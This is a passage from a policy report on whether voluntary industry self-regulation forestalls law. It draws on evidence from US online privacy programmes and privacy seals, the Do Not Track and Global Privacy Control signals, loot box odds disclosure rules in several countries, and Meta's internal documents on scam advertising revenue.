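Voluntary measures can pre-empt a law only if they reduce demand for it. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this in experiments that gave American voters, environmental activists and government officials information about voluntary environmental programmes and measured how it affected their desire for regulation. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. The effect on activists and officials is striking because they have more reason than most voters to know the difference between a modest programme and a strict rule.

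The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. In their 2017 working paper, Malhotra and colleagues had reported an effect only when nearly all companies joined. A few companies that refuse to join can therefore undermine the strategy for the rest. This helps explain why trade associations run so many of these programmes, and why the chemical association made Responsible Care a condition of membership.

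These experiments measured attitudes, and a drop in support for a rule does not always prevent its adoption. They also concerned the environment, and people may feel differently about scams or harm to children. But they support the model's claim that the public can be satisfied with less than a law would give it, which would otherwise be the easiest part to doubt. If information about a programme is enough to reduce demand for a law, there is a risk that companies will benefit before anyone has checked whether the programme works, and Responsible Care shows that it may not.

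### From factories to platforms

Cusumano and colleagues looked for guidance in older industries that resemble platforms more closely than chemical plants do. Cinemas and broadcasters connected audiences with studios and advertisers, and faced disputes about harmful content. Video-game makers faced similar disputes and, like the film studios, adopted age ratings to keep regulators away. Computerised airline reservation systems listed flights from several airlines and favoured some in their search results. Google and Amazon now face the same complaint, that their search engines rank their own products above rivals' products.

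The early film industry followed the model closely. Chicago began censoring films in 1907, and in 1915 the Supreme Court upheld a similar Ohio law. In 1922 the studios founded an association, largely to prevent more censorship. Its first list of things to avoid came from what censors "habitually condemned", so the industry based its standard on what the law would otherwise have required. Producers mostly ignored the list because following it was bad for business, and the association gained real influence over them only under the threat of censorship laws and boycotts.

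Cusumano and colleagues argue that platforms have a further reason to restrain themselves, because they all depend on people trusting the internet. Each platform can profit by eroding that trust, much as each fishing boat can profit by overfishing, until all of them suffer. But Cusumano and colleagues also note that the big platforms' revenues kept rising while their reputations fell. As long as that continues, the loss of trust is a weak deterrent, and the companies have more to fear from governments.

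Pre-emption should be easier for platforms than for chemical companies in some ways. A handful of large companies can agree on a code more readily than 1,500 firms, and the experiments suggest that full participation matters a great deal. But Cusumano and colleagues point out that no single company dominated the older industries they studied. A dominant platform may feel able to ignore its rivals' code, which would then cover only a small part of the market.

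Researchers could show which factories cleaned up because the law made every plant report its releases in pounds. Outsiders rarely have comparable figures for scam advertisements or misused personal data, and people can't easily campaign against a harm they can't see. In the model, this makes organising harder, so companies need to offer less voluntary protection. The lack of figures also makes an empty programme harder to expose.

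Platforms can also reverse their protections much more easily than factories can. A factory that has installed cleaner equipment will probably keep it after politicians lose interest, whereas StubHub went back to showing fees late in the purchase across its whole website in a single day. The evidence from factories may therefore understate how quickly platforms would weaken their protections once a threat recedes. American online privacy programmes allow a more direct test, because the threat of a privacy law rose and fell several times while they were running.

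## What happened to online privacy programmes as the threat of a law rose and fell?

In March 1998, forty Federal Trade Commission employees spent two weeks looking for privacy notices on more than 1,400 websites. The United States had no general law on what websites could do with visitors' personal information, and internet companies hoped to prevent one by regulating themselves.

### Two years of pressure

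The FTC judged websites by four principles. Notice means telling people what information a site collects and how the site uses it. Choice means letting people refuse further uses of their information. Access means letting them see and correct their records, and security means keeping those records accurate and safe from misuse.

In 1998, FTC staff surveyed a sample of 674 American commercial sites and found that 92 percent collected personal information, while only 14 percent told visitors anything about what they did with it. The agency asked Congress for a law to protect children's privacy, which Congress passed that year, and gave the industry more time to regulate itself on everything else. Mary Culnan of Georgetown University ran an industry-funded survey in 1999. In early 2000, the FTC surveyed 335 randomly chosen sites and 91 of the 100 busiest.

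| | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any privacy statement, random sample | 14% | 66% | 88% |
| Full privacy policy, random sample | 2% | 44% | 62% |
| All four principles at least partly covered, random sample | no figure | 10% | 20% |
| Any privacy statement, busiest sites | 71% | 93% | 100% |

The first row exaggerates the improvement. The 1998 sample represented all American commercial sites, whereas the later ones included only sites with many visitors, and the FTC (1999) warned that the results could not be compared directly because the sampling differed. The busiest sites are a fairer guide, and they started from 71 percent. Staff also counted any statement, even "This is a secure order form". The FTC's *Privacy Online* (2000) therefore looked at what the statements covered, and found that four in five randomly chosen sites that collected personal information missed at least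 one of the principles entirely.

In May 2000 the FTC's commissioners voted three to two to ask Congress for a law requiring all four principles. Commissioner Orson Swindle dissented, arguing that self-regulation was making "continued, significant progress" and that the majority had ignored what a law would cost (FTC, 2000). Thomas Leary, who dissented in part, wanted a narrower law that required clear notice from all businesses, online and offline.

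Notices had spread without a general privacy law, as Swindle said, but they did so while the FTC was counting them and deciding in public whether to ask for one. The moderate version of the claim about legal pressure requires this kind of specific, earlier threat. Sites also did most on notice, the cheapest of the four principles, as the pre-emption model would predict. Swindle's dissent explained the weak results on access and security more charitably, saying that even the FTC's expert committee had found those principles hard to put into practice.

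The threat soon receded. Congress did not pass the law, and in October 2001 the FTC's new chairman, Timothy Muris, said it was too soon to recommend one.

### What became of the programmes

The World Privacy Forum's *Many Failures*, a history by Gellman and Dixon (2011), follows the main industry programmes from this period.

| Programme | Start | Founders | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual Reference Services Group | 1997, at an FTC workshop | Fourteen companies that sold information for identifying or finding people | Closed in September 2001 |
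| Online Privacy Alliance | 1998 | Christine Varney, a former FTC commissioner, with over 60 companies and associations | Posted no news of its own after November 2001 |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 1998, after the Clinton administration called for self-regulation | The Better Business Bureaus, with corporate sponsors | Stopped taking applicants in 2007 |
| Network Advertising Initiative | 1999, at an FTC workshop | Twelve advertising companies | Shrank to two members, revived in 2008 |
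| Privacy Leadership Initiative | June 2000, weeks after the FTC asked for a law | Executives from IBM, Ford, AT&T and others | Handed over its website in 2002 |

Of the online privacy programmes, the Network Advertising Initiative changed most closely in step with the threat of a law. Advertising networks place advertisements on many websites and use cookies, small files stored in the browser, to track people across them. In November 1999, at an FTC workshop on this practice, the networks promised to write privacy principles. People would be able to opt out of a network's targeted advertising by storing an "opt-out cookie" in their browser. Anyone who later cleared their cookies to protect their privacy would also delete the opt-out.

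Around 2002 and 2003, the initiative had only two members. It then created an associate membership that did not require full compliance, and by 2006 associates outnumbered regular members. It had hired the seal company TRUSTe to enforce its rules, although TRUSTe was also a member for one year. TRUSTe's public reports on complaints shrank until it stopped issuing them separately in 2006. The World Privacy Forum found no evidence that anyone had carried out the audits the principles required. When the FTC scheduled a new meeting on targeted advertising in 2007, several companies joined or said they would. In 2008 the initiative drafted new principles and asked for public comment, which it had not done for the original principles.

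Gellman and Dixon conclude that the programmes existed to keep regulators away and collapsed once regulators lost interest. Both are privacy advocates, and they infer the companies' motives largely from the timing. The main rival explanation is that the industry had less money. American internet advertising revenue fell from about $8.1 billion in 2000 to $6.0 billion in 2002, according to the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade association. Some advertising networks merged or closed, and the survivors had less to spend on membership fees. This could explain much of the initiative's decline, but it explains the revival less well, because revenue passed its 2000 level in 2004, three years before the FTC's meeting brought in new members.

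Gellman and Dixon also overstate their case against the Individual Reference Services Group. When the group closed, its lawyer said that a 1999 financial privacy law, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, now regulated the same information. Gellman and Dixon call this deceptive, arguing that companies that look people up are not financial institutions. But the group's members included the three big credit bureaus, and FTC rules under the Act restricted the bureaus' sale of names, addresses and Social Security numbers. The group sued to block those rules, and a federal court upheld them in April 2001, so a law had at least partly replaced the group's programme.

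BBBOnLine doesn't fit the pattern well either. Its privacy seal programme was the most demanding, with outside verification and a procedure for disputes, yet it went on accepting applicants for years after the threat of a law faded and stopped just as the FTC's interest returned. It had signed up only 244 companies by 2000, and may have been too strict to attract enough companies.

Websites kept their privacy notices when the pressure for a law eased. Adkinson, Eisenach and Lenard, of the free-market Progress & Freedom Foundation, repeated the FTC's survey in December 2001 and found that notices had become more common. The share of the busiest sites that let third parties place cookies had fallen from 78 to 48 percent, though the advertising slump may explain some of the drop. A notice costs almost nothing to keep once a lawyer has written it, while an enforcement body needs money every year.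 The claim that voluntary protection lasts only with law behind it therefore fits the enforcement bodies better than the notices.

### Privacy seals

A privacy seal is a badge that a website may display if it meets a certifier's standards. Websites pay the certifier for the seal (TRUSTe charged up to $7,999 a year), so a certifier loses income when it turns sites away. Visitors seldom know what the standards are, so a lax seal can reassure them as much as a strict one, and dishonest sites have the most to gain from this.

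*Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether untrustworthy sites were getting certified. It used ratings of about half a million popular websites from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software signed up for mailing lists and installed downloads, then recorded the spam and spyware that followed. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4 percent of TRUSTe's certified sites untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 percent of sites without TRUSTe's seal. It rated about 1 percent of BBBOnLine's certified sites untrustworthy, but that was three sites out of 287, too small a sample to show that they were better than average.

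TRUSTe rarely punished its members. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and decided that none of them required a member to change anything. In 2004 it cleared Gratis Internet after users complained. New York's attorney general later found that Gratis had sold the personal details of 7.2 million people, contrary to its privacy policy.

TRUSTe (2006) replied to an early version of the study that 12 percent of applicants failed to earn its seal, that every certified site had to make changes first, and that it had expelled Gratis before New York sued. It added that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy, a reasonable objection because a site can flood people with email without breaking its privacy policy. Edelman also disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. His figures are stronger evidence that the seal was a poor guide to safe websites than that certified sites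 broke their privacy promises.

### Do Not Track and its successor

In late 2010, with Congress again interested in privacy, FTC staff proposed a single setting that would let people refuse tracking everywhere, to be created through legislation or "robust, enforceable self-regulation". Microsoft and Apple added a Do Not Track setting to their browsers within months, and Google followed in November 2012, according to LWN. The setting made the browser send a request not to track whenever a person opened a page. Websites could ignore the request, whereas Apple's later tracking prompt withholds an identifier from apps.

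At a White House event in February 2012, the Digital Advertising Alliance, an industry body, promised to start honouring browsers' Do Not Track signals. Microsoft then decided to turn the signal on by default. Advertisers objected that it would then express Microsoft's preference and not the user's (Zimmeck, Pandit and colleagues, 2025, *Can the GPC standard eliminate consent banners in the EU?*). They also complained that nobody had agreed on what "tracking" meant. The alliance left the talks on a common standard in 2013 (Consumer Watchdog, *Web Standards Group Plans To Continue Do-Not-Track Effort*). The talks ended in 2019 because of insufficient deployment, according to *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)*, the final text from W3C, the web's standards body.

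The objection to Microsoft's default was fair, but it did not apply to people who had turned on the setting themselves in other browsers. Advertisers largely ignored those people's choices too, and no law stopped them. A 2013 California law required websites to disclose how they responded to the signal but left them free to disregard it.

Global Privacy Control (GPC) is a similar browser signal for opting out of the sale or sharing of personal data. California has required businesses covered by its privacy law to honour it since January 2021, and Colorado, Connecticut, New Jersey and Oregon have since done the same. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a California case that partly concerned its failure to honour the signal. *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back* (2023) reports that the number of privacy policies that mentioned such signals in its dataset rose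 from 257 in November 2022 to 1,350 a year later.

*PrivAudit* (Dawoud, Krishnamurthy and Aggarwal, 2026) compared the two signals on 915 websites. The researchers visited each site from California in mid-2025 with no signal, with Do Not Track and with GPC, and counted the cookies it set. The table shows how far each signal reduced advertising cookies set by outside companies.

| | Do Not Track | GPC |
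|---|---|---|
| 552 sites bound by California's law | 8% | 41% |
| 363 sites not bound by it | 23% | 34% |

The binding signal, Global Privacy Control (GPC), was more effective than the voluntary one by 33 percentage points on sites that had to obey it and by 11 points on sites that did not, which suggests that the law made a difference. When the count includes advertising cookies set by the sites themselves, the advantage falls to 21 points on bound sites and rises slightly to 12 on exempt ones. The exempt sites also often belong to smaller or non-profit organisations, so the two groups differ in more than their legal obligations. Some exempt sites may respond to GPC because they use the same software as companies that must.

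Even where the law requires sites to honour the Global Privacy Control (GPC) signal, many appear to disregard it. Dawoud and colleagues had cookie data for 151 sites that were legally bound to honour GPC and promised in their policies to do so. Of these, 43 set at least as many advertising cookies with the signal on as with it off. This does not prove that they broke the law, which restricts selling and sharing data rather than setting cookies. *Explaining GPC* (Rijo, 2026) cites a March 2026 audit of 7,634 sites that found Google ignoring the signal in 86 percent of cases. The auditor, webXray, wrote of "industrial-scale noncompliance" (CalMatters, 2026). According to Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured*, the firm markets its tool to lawyers looking for privacy violations, so it benefits from finding them. Still, the incentive formula predicts weak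 compliance when a few companies pay about a million dollars and most pay nothing. *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time* (Hausladen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls for more effective enforcement, especially against big publishers.

California is tightening the rule. A state law requires browsers to offer an opt-out signal from 1 January 2027 (Orrick, *California enacts browser opt-out signal legislation*, 2025). Google's Chrome will probably show the setting only in places that require it (Cubbins, *Chrome's GPC privacy toggle will seemingly only show up where required*, 2026). On 4 December 2026 the state's privacy agency, CalPrivacy (2026), proposed regulations that would expressly name Global Privacy Control (GPC) and make businesses honour a signal before they load tracking technology used to sell or share data. The agency is taking comments until 20 January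 2027.

### When breaking a promise is illegal

American law gives voluntary promises some force. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices, so the FTC can charge a company with deception if it breaks its published privacy policy. The same principle covers other public promises to consumers, including an AI company's promises about safety. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. Instead, it obtains an order, often lasting twenty years, and can seek penalties if the company violates it.

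Google accepted such an order in 2011 over Buzz, a social network it had launched inside Gmail. The following year the FTC alleged that Google had told users of Apple's Safari browser that its default settings would keep them out of Google's advertising tracking, and had then bypassed those settings. The complaint also cited Google's claim to follow the Network Advertising Initiative's voluntary code. Google paid $22.5 million without admitting liability. This was then the largest penalty for violating an FTC order, but it equalled only about five hours of Google's 2011 revenue.

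In the second case, the FTC alleged in 2014 that TRUSTe itself had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual checks it advertised between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000. The allegations support Edelman's doubts about how carefully TRUSTe supervised its members.

This kind of enforcement gives companies a reason to promise little. A website deceives nobody if it says that it ignores Do Not Track, and Dawoud and colleagues found such a statement in almost a third of the 933 privacy policies they examined. Fewer than 2 percent described in detail how the site's cookies responded to a visitor's consent or refusal. A company can also openly withdraw a promise for the future, which makes it harder to punish for deception than a company that secretly breaks one.

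### What a privacy law can cost

Swindle had little evidence for his complaint about costs in 2000. In his dissent from the FTC's report, he cited companies said to be abandoning online services for children to avoid the new children's privacy law. Economists had far more to study after May 2018, when the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect. The GDPR requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data, and allows fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide turnover.

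In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the law led about a third of available apps to leave and that launches of new apps fell by half. Using an economic model, they estimated that the law would reduce consumers' benefit from apps by about a third in the long run.

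Counting apps can mislead, because an abandoned torch app counts as much as a popular map, and some of the apps that left may have depended on misusing data. The economists' stronger argument is that nobody can tell beforehand which new apps will succeed, so fewer launches should mean fewer successes. The size of the effect is less certain, because the store serves the whole world and there is no clear group of apps unaffected by the law to use as a comparison. Google was also changing the store's rules during these years. The estimate doesn't include the value of the privacy that people gained.

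The law also led many European websites to add consent banners. Zimmeck and colleagues note that many banners break the rules they are meant to satisfy, and that people tire of answering them. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed easing the burden on businesses, partly by letting people state their choices through an automatic signal like GPC.

Defenders of lighter regulation also warn that privacy law helps the largest companies. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, studied more than 27,000 websites and the outside suppliers they used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. One week after the GDPR took effect, sites were using 15 percent fewer of these suppliers for European visitors. A standard index of market concentration had risen 17 percent, mainly because Google and Facebook gained share. The law was partly meant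 to make sites send data to fewer companies, but smaller suppliers bore much of the loss. Both overall changes had disappeared by the end of 2018, though some of the effect lasted among advertising suppliers, whom regulators were watching most closely. Websites may have dropped suppliers when they expected large fines and taken them back when few fines came.

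## Do companies follow the same rule more often when it is law?

The American privacy programmes show how companies in one country behaved as the threat of a law rose and fell. Video games allow a comparison between countries, because several apply nearly the same rule to games, some by law and others mainly through industry self-regulation.

The product is the loot box, a purchase with a random reward. A player pays real money to open a treasure chest or a pack of football cards, or to spin a prize wheel, and may get a rare character or something almost worthless. *What are the odds?* (Xiao, Henderson and Newall, 2023) mentions a £2.50 loot box with a 1 in 125,000 chance of certain rewards. It also cites surveys in which 22.9 percent of British 11-to-16-year-olds had paid for loot boxes in 2019 and 10.3 percent in 2022.

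The rule requires companies to publish the odds. This is easy because companies set the odds themselves, but players who see how poor their chances are may buy less.

### The rule in five places

Apple requires every game in its App Store to disclose loot box odds before purchase. Mainland China made disclosure a legal requirement in 2017, Taiwan in 2023 and South Korea in 2024. Britain and the Netherlands have no law specific to loot boxes. Because Apple's rule is the same in every country, differences in compliance between countries may show what a specific law adds.

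Leon Xiao, a researcher at City University of Hong Kong, and various colleagues have measured compliance in all five places. They take the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in a country and play each one for up to about an hour to check whether it has loot boxes and publishes their odds. A game with loot boxes counts as compliant if it publishes odds for at least one of them.

| Place | When | Specific law? | Compliance rate |
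|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | Mid-2020 | Yes | 95.6% |
| Mainland China | Early 2024 | Yes | 96.9% |
| South Korea | Early 2024 | Yes | 84.4% |
| Taiwan | September 2025 | Yes | 89.2% |
| Britain | Mid-2021 | No | 64.0% |
| Britain | July to December 2024 | No | 63.0% |
| Netherlands | Mid-2024 | No | 34.9% |

Xiao and Park (2025), in *Better than industry self-regulation*, call the Chinese, Korean, Dutch and earlier British results directly comparable because the studies used largely identical methods. However, the Korean study used a stricter test than the 2021 British one, which makes the law look weaker than it is. The Korean study counted odds only if the purchase screen showed players where to find them, whereas the British study also counted odds that appeared only on a game's website.

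The Dutch sample also exaggerates the gap because it contained many social casino games, in which people pay to play poker or slot machines but can't cash out their winnings. Without these games, the Dutch rate rises to 48.4 percent, compared with 85.1 percent in South Korea. Many of the Korean games were also popular only in South Korea, and a regulator can punish a local company more easily than a foreign one. Culture may also contribute to the gap.

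The rates differ more between Britain and the Netherlands than between Britain and South Korea, so the law can't be the only influence. Still, every rate under a specific law is at least 20 percentage points higher than every rate without one. Xiao took part in all seven measurements. He also files complaints against game companies and argues for stricter laws, but he and his colleagues publish their screenshots, so the companies can check the results.

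The Dutch consumer regulator issued guidelines in 2020 saying that existing consumer law requires games to disclose the odds of each loot box outcome, but regulators did not enforce this. *Failing to protect the online consumer* (Xiao, 2025) found perfect compliance with only one of the guidelines' requirements, telling people that a game contains in-game purchases. Xiao attributes that compliance to active enforcement and to Apple, which built the notice into its store. Apple could presumably do more about odds as well, but it keeps a share of each loot box sale.

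### Britain's second attempt at self-regulation

In July 2022 the British government asked the games industry to improve its protections and said it "will not hesitate to consider legislative options" if the industry failed. A year later the trade body Ukie published eleven principles and gave companies twelve months to adopt them. Xiao and Lund (2025), in *Non-compliance with and non-enforcement of UK loot box industry self-regulation*, checked the top 100 games before and after the deadline.

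| What the principles require | Before the deadline | After the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Odds for every loot box found | 13.3% | 8.6% |
| A notice on the store page that the game has loot boxes | 9.6% | 23.5% |
| A parent's consent before anyone under 18 buys one | 0% | 0% |

Before the deadline, 59.0 percent of games published odds for at least one loot box, and 63.0 percent did after it, about the same as in 2021. The new principles therefore seem to have had little effect beyond that of Apple's rule. Comparing Britain at different times also avoids the problem of cultural differences between countries.

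Some games turned away players who admitted to being under 18, and counting those games as compliant would raise the figure in the table's last row to 12.5 percent. Ukie objected that the test behind this figure ignored Apple's parental controls, which let parents approve purchases. Xiao and Lund reply that a parent usually sees a request to buy in-game currency, such as gems, and never learns that the child then spent it on loot boxes.

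In June 2024, Xiao sent Ukie and the government a list of games that broke the rules, with evidence. When the researchers checked again, 70 of the games with missing odds still sold loot boxes, and none had fixed the problem. Apple had not removed any of the games on the list. Ukie had warned of delistings and "severe fines", but it had no power to impose either itself and relied on the app stores and the industry's age-rating organisations to do so.

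This result is a problem for the claim that a credible threat of law produces protection. The government had made a threat, and the industry responded with promises that most companies then ignored. Electronic Arts, which helped design the principles, did not disclose the odds of some loot boxes in its game *Golf Clash*. The threat may have been too vague to work. Xiao asked both the government and Ukie to say in advance what compliance rate would satisfy them, and neither did. But explicit threats did no better at the industrial plants that Short and Toffel studied.

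Pressure on individual companies worked better. After the deadline, 19 of the 68 games that researchers had already studied carried a loot box notice, compared with none of the 13 games they were studying for the first time. Some companies had added notices after Xiao complained to advertising regulators. In the Netherlands, he complained on behalf of a child about My.Games's *Rush Royale*. The company added the odds before the Dutch advertising regulator ruled against it, and said it had dealt with most of the concerns, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Dutch ad regulator rules against My.Games over in-game purchase disclosures*. The British advertising regulator is an industry body, so some of these changes happened without a court or a fine.

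### South Korea turns a code into a law

South Korea's games industry adopted its own rule on odds in February 2017. The industry's self-regulator consistently reported compliance above 90 percent and published a monthly list of games that broke the rule, mostly foreign ones. Some companies took no notice, and the American game *Dota 2* stayed on the list for more than five years.

In December 2020, a South Korean legislator proposed requiring companies by law to publish loot box odds, but the bill stalled. *Learnings from the case of maple refugees* (Park et al., 2023) describes how, in February 2021, an update to *Maple Story*, a popular online game by the Korean company Nexon, set off an unprecedented player revolt over its loot boxes. The Fair Trade Commission, the country's consumer protection regulator, investigated Nexon and found internal documents showing that the company had deliberately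 published false odds. The commission fined Nexon 11.6 billion won (about $8.9 million) in January 2024.

By then parliament had amended the games law to require companies to publish the odds of every individual reward from 22 March 2024. If a company publishes no odds, the government first orders it to correct the problem. If the company ignores the order, it risks a fine of up to 20 million won (about $14,500) or up to two years' imprisonment for those responsible.

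The Game Rating and Administration Committee, a public body, monitors the most popular games and follows up complaints from players. In the first 100 days it examined 1,255 cases and requested 266 corrections, of which companies made 185. It had the ministry issue formal orders in five of the remaining cases. All five were against foreign companies, and none of the companies had complied by early July. The committee said it would ask Apple and Google to remove such games from their Korean stores, although players would then lose things they had paid for.

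Xiao and Park began their study on the day the law took effect, only a week after the government published its English guidance, so their compliance figure of 84.4 percent may understate the law's eventual effect. The figure is lower than what the industry had reported for its own scheme, but this doesn't show that compliance fell. The self-regulator had an interest in a high number and may have checked only the most obvious loot boxes. Nobody had measured compliance independently before the law, so we can't tell how much it improved.

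Electronic Arts provides more direct evidence of a change. Its football game app told British players that their chance of certain rewards was "<1%". The Korean law required the company to give the actual figure, 0.045 percent, or about 1 in 2,200.

Some fines for false odds have been smaller than Nexon's. In April 2025 the Fair Trade Commission fined two companies, Gravity and WeMade, a total of 5 million won, about $3,500, according to MLex's *South Korean gaming companies fined for misleading loot-box probabilities* (2025). Gravity had overstated some odds by up to eight times, and both companies earned about three-quarters of their revenue from loot boxes. The news site KoreaGameDesk reports that South Korea's President Lee has since complained that "the expected profit exceeds the penalty", which is the same reasoning as in the incentive formula. Companies have also faced punitive damages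 since August 2025, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's *South Korea is Expected to Tighten its Loot Box Probability Disclosure Laws* (2026).

The law also has a loophole. When players must fight through a dungeon to win a loot box, and the game normally offers a few free attempts, the committee treats the loot box as free, even if a player paid for an extra attempt. The company then need not publish the odds. Xiao and Park warn that this rewards companies for making their loot boxes more complicated.

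### Belgium's ban on paper

Belgium went further than any of these countries in 2018, when its gambling regulator decided that paid loot boxes were illegal under existing gambling law. But in mid-2022, 82 of the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Belgium still sold them. In Britain, which had no ban, 77 of the top 100 sold them a year earlier.

Xiao and Park explain that the regulator lacked the resources to enforce the ban. It had the staff and budget to supervise a traditional gambling industry, but many game companies are small and based abroad. The companies behind *Diablo Immortal* did choose not to release it in Belgium because of the ban, but for most companies the expected penalty was close to zero. An unenforced ban may even do harm if parents pay less attention because they believe it protects their children.

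In Taiwan, game companies often followed one part of a loot box law and ignored another. Huang, Xiao and Xiong (2026), in *Warning! Poor Compliance with Loot Box Probability Disclosure and Warning Regulations*, found that 89.2 percent of games disclosed the odds for at least one loot box, but only 23.7 percent displayed the compulsory warning that buyers may not get what they want. Twenty-one games did not display the warning even though their terms and conditions mentioned the duty to do so. Apple and other governments also require companies to disclose odds, but no other country requires this warning. Companies may therefore have published odds in Taiwan partly because they had already prepared them for other markets.

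### Following the rule and helping the player

A game can count as compliant even if players learn very little about the odds. In Taiwan, only 36.6 percent of games published odds for every loot box found. That is four times the British rate, but most games still broke the law. In South Korea, 76 games published odds, but only 31 of them displayed the odds automatically or had a button that mentioned probabilities. Most of the others put them behind a small symbol such as a question mark. *Mafia42* sent players to its "official cafe", an online forum that requires an identity check for full access. The researchers counted this as compliance because the information was there. Such cases come close to symbolic compliance, which also occurs in online services for children.

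The researchers could not check whether the published odds were true without buying huge numbers of loot boxes or seeing company records, so they would have counted a game with false odds like those in *Maple Story* as compliant.

Even clear and accurate odds may not change players' spending much. Xiao, Fraser and Newall (2022), in *Opening Pandora's Loot Box*, surveyed 879 players in mainland China. Of those who bought loot boxes, 84.6 percent had seen published odds. Only 19.3 percent of that group said they had spent less as a result, and about 10 percent said they had spent more. The players volunteered through gaming forums and similar channels, most were young men, and people don't always know what has influenced their spending.

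An experiment gives some reason to think that clear odds help. In *Deceptively Framed Lotteries in Consumer Markets*, Dertwinkel-Kalt, Normann and colleagues (2025) paired 401 sellers with 401 buyers, all adults in Britain. Each lottery had a 1 percent chance of a jackpot, a larger chance of a 10-coin prize, and otherwise paid nothing, which made it worth about 4 coins on average. Some sellers could merge the odds of the two prizes, so that a buyer might see only a 30 percent chance of winning "either 10 coins or 120 coins". Sellers with this option used it 79 percent of the time.

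Buyers who saw the full odds were willing to pay about 13 coins on average, three times what the lottery was worth, while those who saw merged odds were willing to pay about 20. Buyers who saw merged odds also guessed that they would win the jackpot 19 times in 100, compared with 5 for buyers who had seen the correct figure of 1 percent. Clear odds could have a smaller effect in a real game, because the experiment put them in front of buyers and many games hide them behind a button.

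The merged odds resemble a common kind of partial disclosure. South Korean law requires games to publish the odds for each individual reward, but 22 of the 76 games that published odds did not do this. A player might learn the chance of getting some "legendary" character but not of getting the one they want. These games still count towards the 84.4 percent.

None of these studies measured how much players spent before and after a disclosure law. Game companies have that data, and Xiao and Park argue that South Korea's law should have required them to share it with researchers.

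## What do Meta's internal documents show about scam advertising?

Researchers usually have to guess why companies hide the odds in their games, but some of Meta's reasoning about scam advertising is public. In November and December 2025, Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters described a cache of internal documents from Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The Pulitzer Prizes later honoured and republished their reports. Staff in Meta's finance, legal, public policy and safety departments wrote the documents over four years. In some of them, staff compared the cost of stopping scams with the likely fines for letting them run.

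Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams." Reuters chose which passages to publish, and a strategy memo doesn't always become policy. But Stone mostly disputed what the figures and plans meant, not whether Meta's staff wrote them.

### What scam advertisements earn

In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10 percent of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta spokesman Andy Stone called this estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements. He said the true figure was lower but declined to give it. A narrower estimate is safer for judging Meta's incentives because it covers only "higher risk" scam advertisements, which show clear signs of fraud. These advertisements were shown to users about 15 billion times a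 day and brought in about $7 billion a year.

Meta's software estimates how likely each advertiser is to be a scammer, and Meta bans only those rated at 95 percent or higher. If the software rates 100 advertisers at 90 percent each, about 90 of them are scammers, but Meta bans none. A 95 percent threshold makes sense if wrongly banning one honest advertiser is as bad as leaving 19 scammers in place. That is unlikely to be true for scam victims, though it may be roughly true for Meta, which loses the honest advertiser's business but bears little of the victims' losses.

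Suspected scammers below the threshold face what Meta calls "penalty bids". Advertisers compete in an auction to appear on Facebook or Instagram, and since 2024 Meta has made suspects pay more to win. They win less often, but Meta earns more each time they do, which offsets some of the lost revenue. Stone said tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue. Penalty bids therefore seem to protect users somewhat at little cost to Meta, and the incentive formula predicts that a platform will adopt such measures unprompted.

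Meta was more cautious about anti-scam measures that cost more. According to Reuters, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers in the first half of 2025 could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15 percent of its revenue, or about $135 million. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said this number came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Some big-spending advertisers could collect more than 500 strikes for breaking the rules without losing their accounts. In 2022, managers told staff to focus on scammers who impersonated celebrities and major brands, because those scams might upset public figures and advertisers.

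### The China team

Meta also gave up a measure that was reducing banned advertising from China. Facebook and Instagram are blocked there, but Chinese companies can advertise on them to people abroad. These companies spent more than $18 billion on such advertising in 2024. Meta calculated that about 19 percent of this money came from advertisements for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. It set up a special team, which cut the share to 9 percent in the second half of 2024.

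Managers asked the team to pause after a change of strategy and "follow-up from Zuck", according to a document from late that year. Meta then disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on new Chinese advertising agencies. By mid-2025 the share had risen back to about 16 percent. Stone said the team was always temporary. He also said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had not ordered its closure but had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

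Reuters mentions no law or regulator behind the team's creation, so this may be another voluntary improvement that contradicts the strong version of the claim about legal pressure. It fits the durability version well, because the improvement lasted only a few months. In May 2025, staff discussed whether to punish large Chinese agencies whose accounts had run millions of dollars' worth of banned advertisements. One staff member answered that they would not, because "the revenue impact is too high."

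### The cost of knowing who advertises

Advertiser verification is an identity check that advertisers must pass before a platform runs their ads. To buy most ads on Meta's platforms, a customer needs only a user account, which requires an email address or phone number, a name and a date of birth. If Meta doesn't check these details, a banned fraudster can simply open another account. An identity check makes this harder, but fraudsters can still use forged documents or rent someone else's account.

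Meta already had experience verifying advertisers' identities. After Russian advertisers posed as American activists during the 2016 presidential election, it began requiring political advertisers to prove their identity and confirm an American address. Rob Leathern, who oversaw that work, expected Meta to extend the checks to other advertisers.

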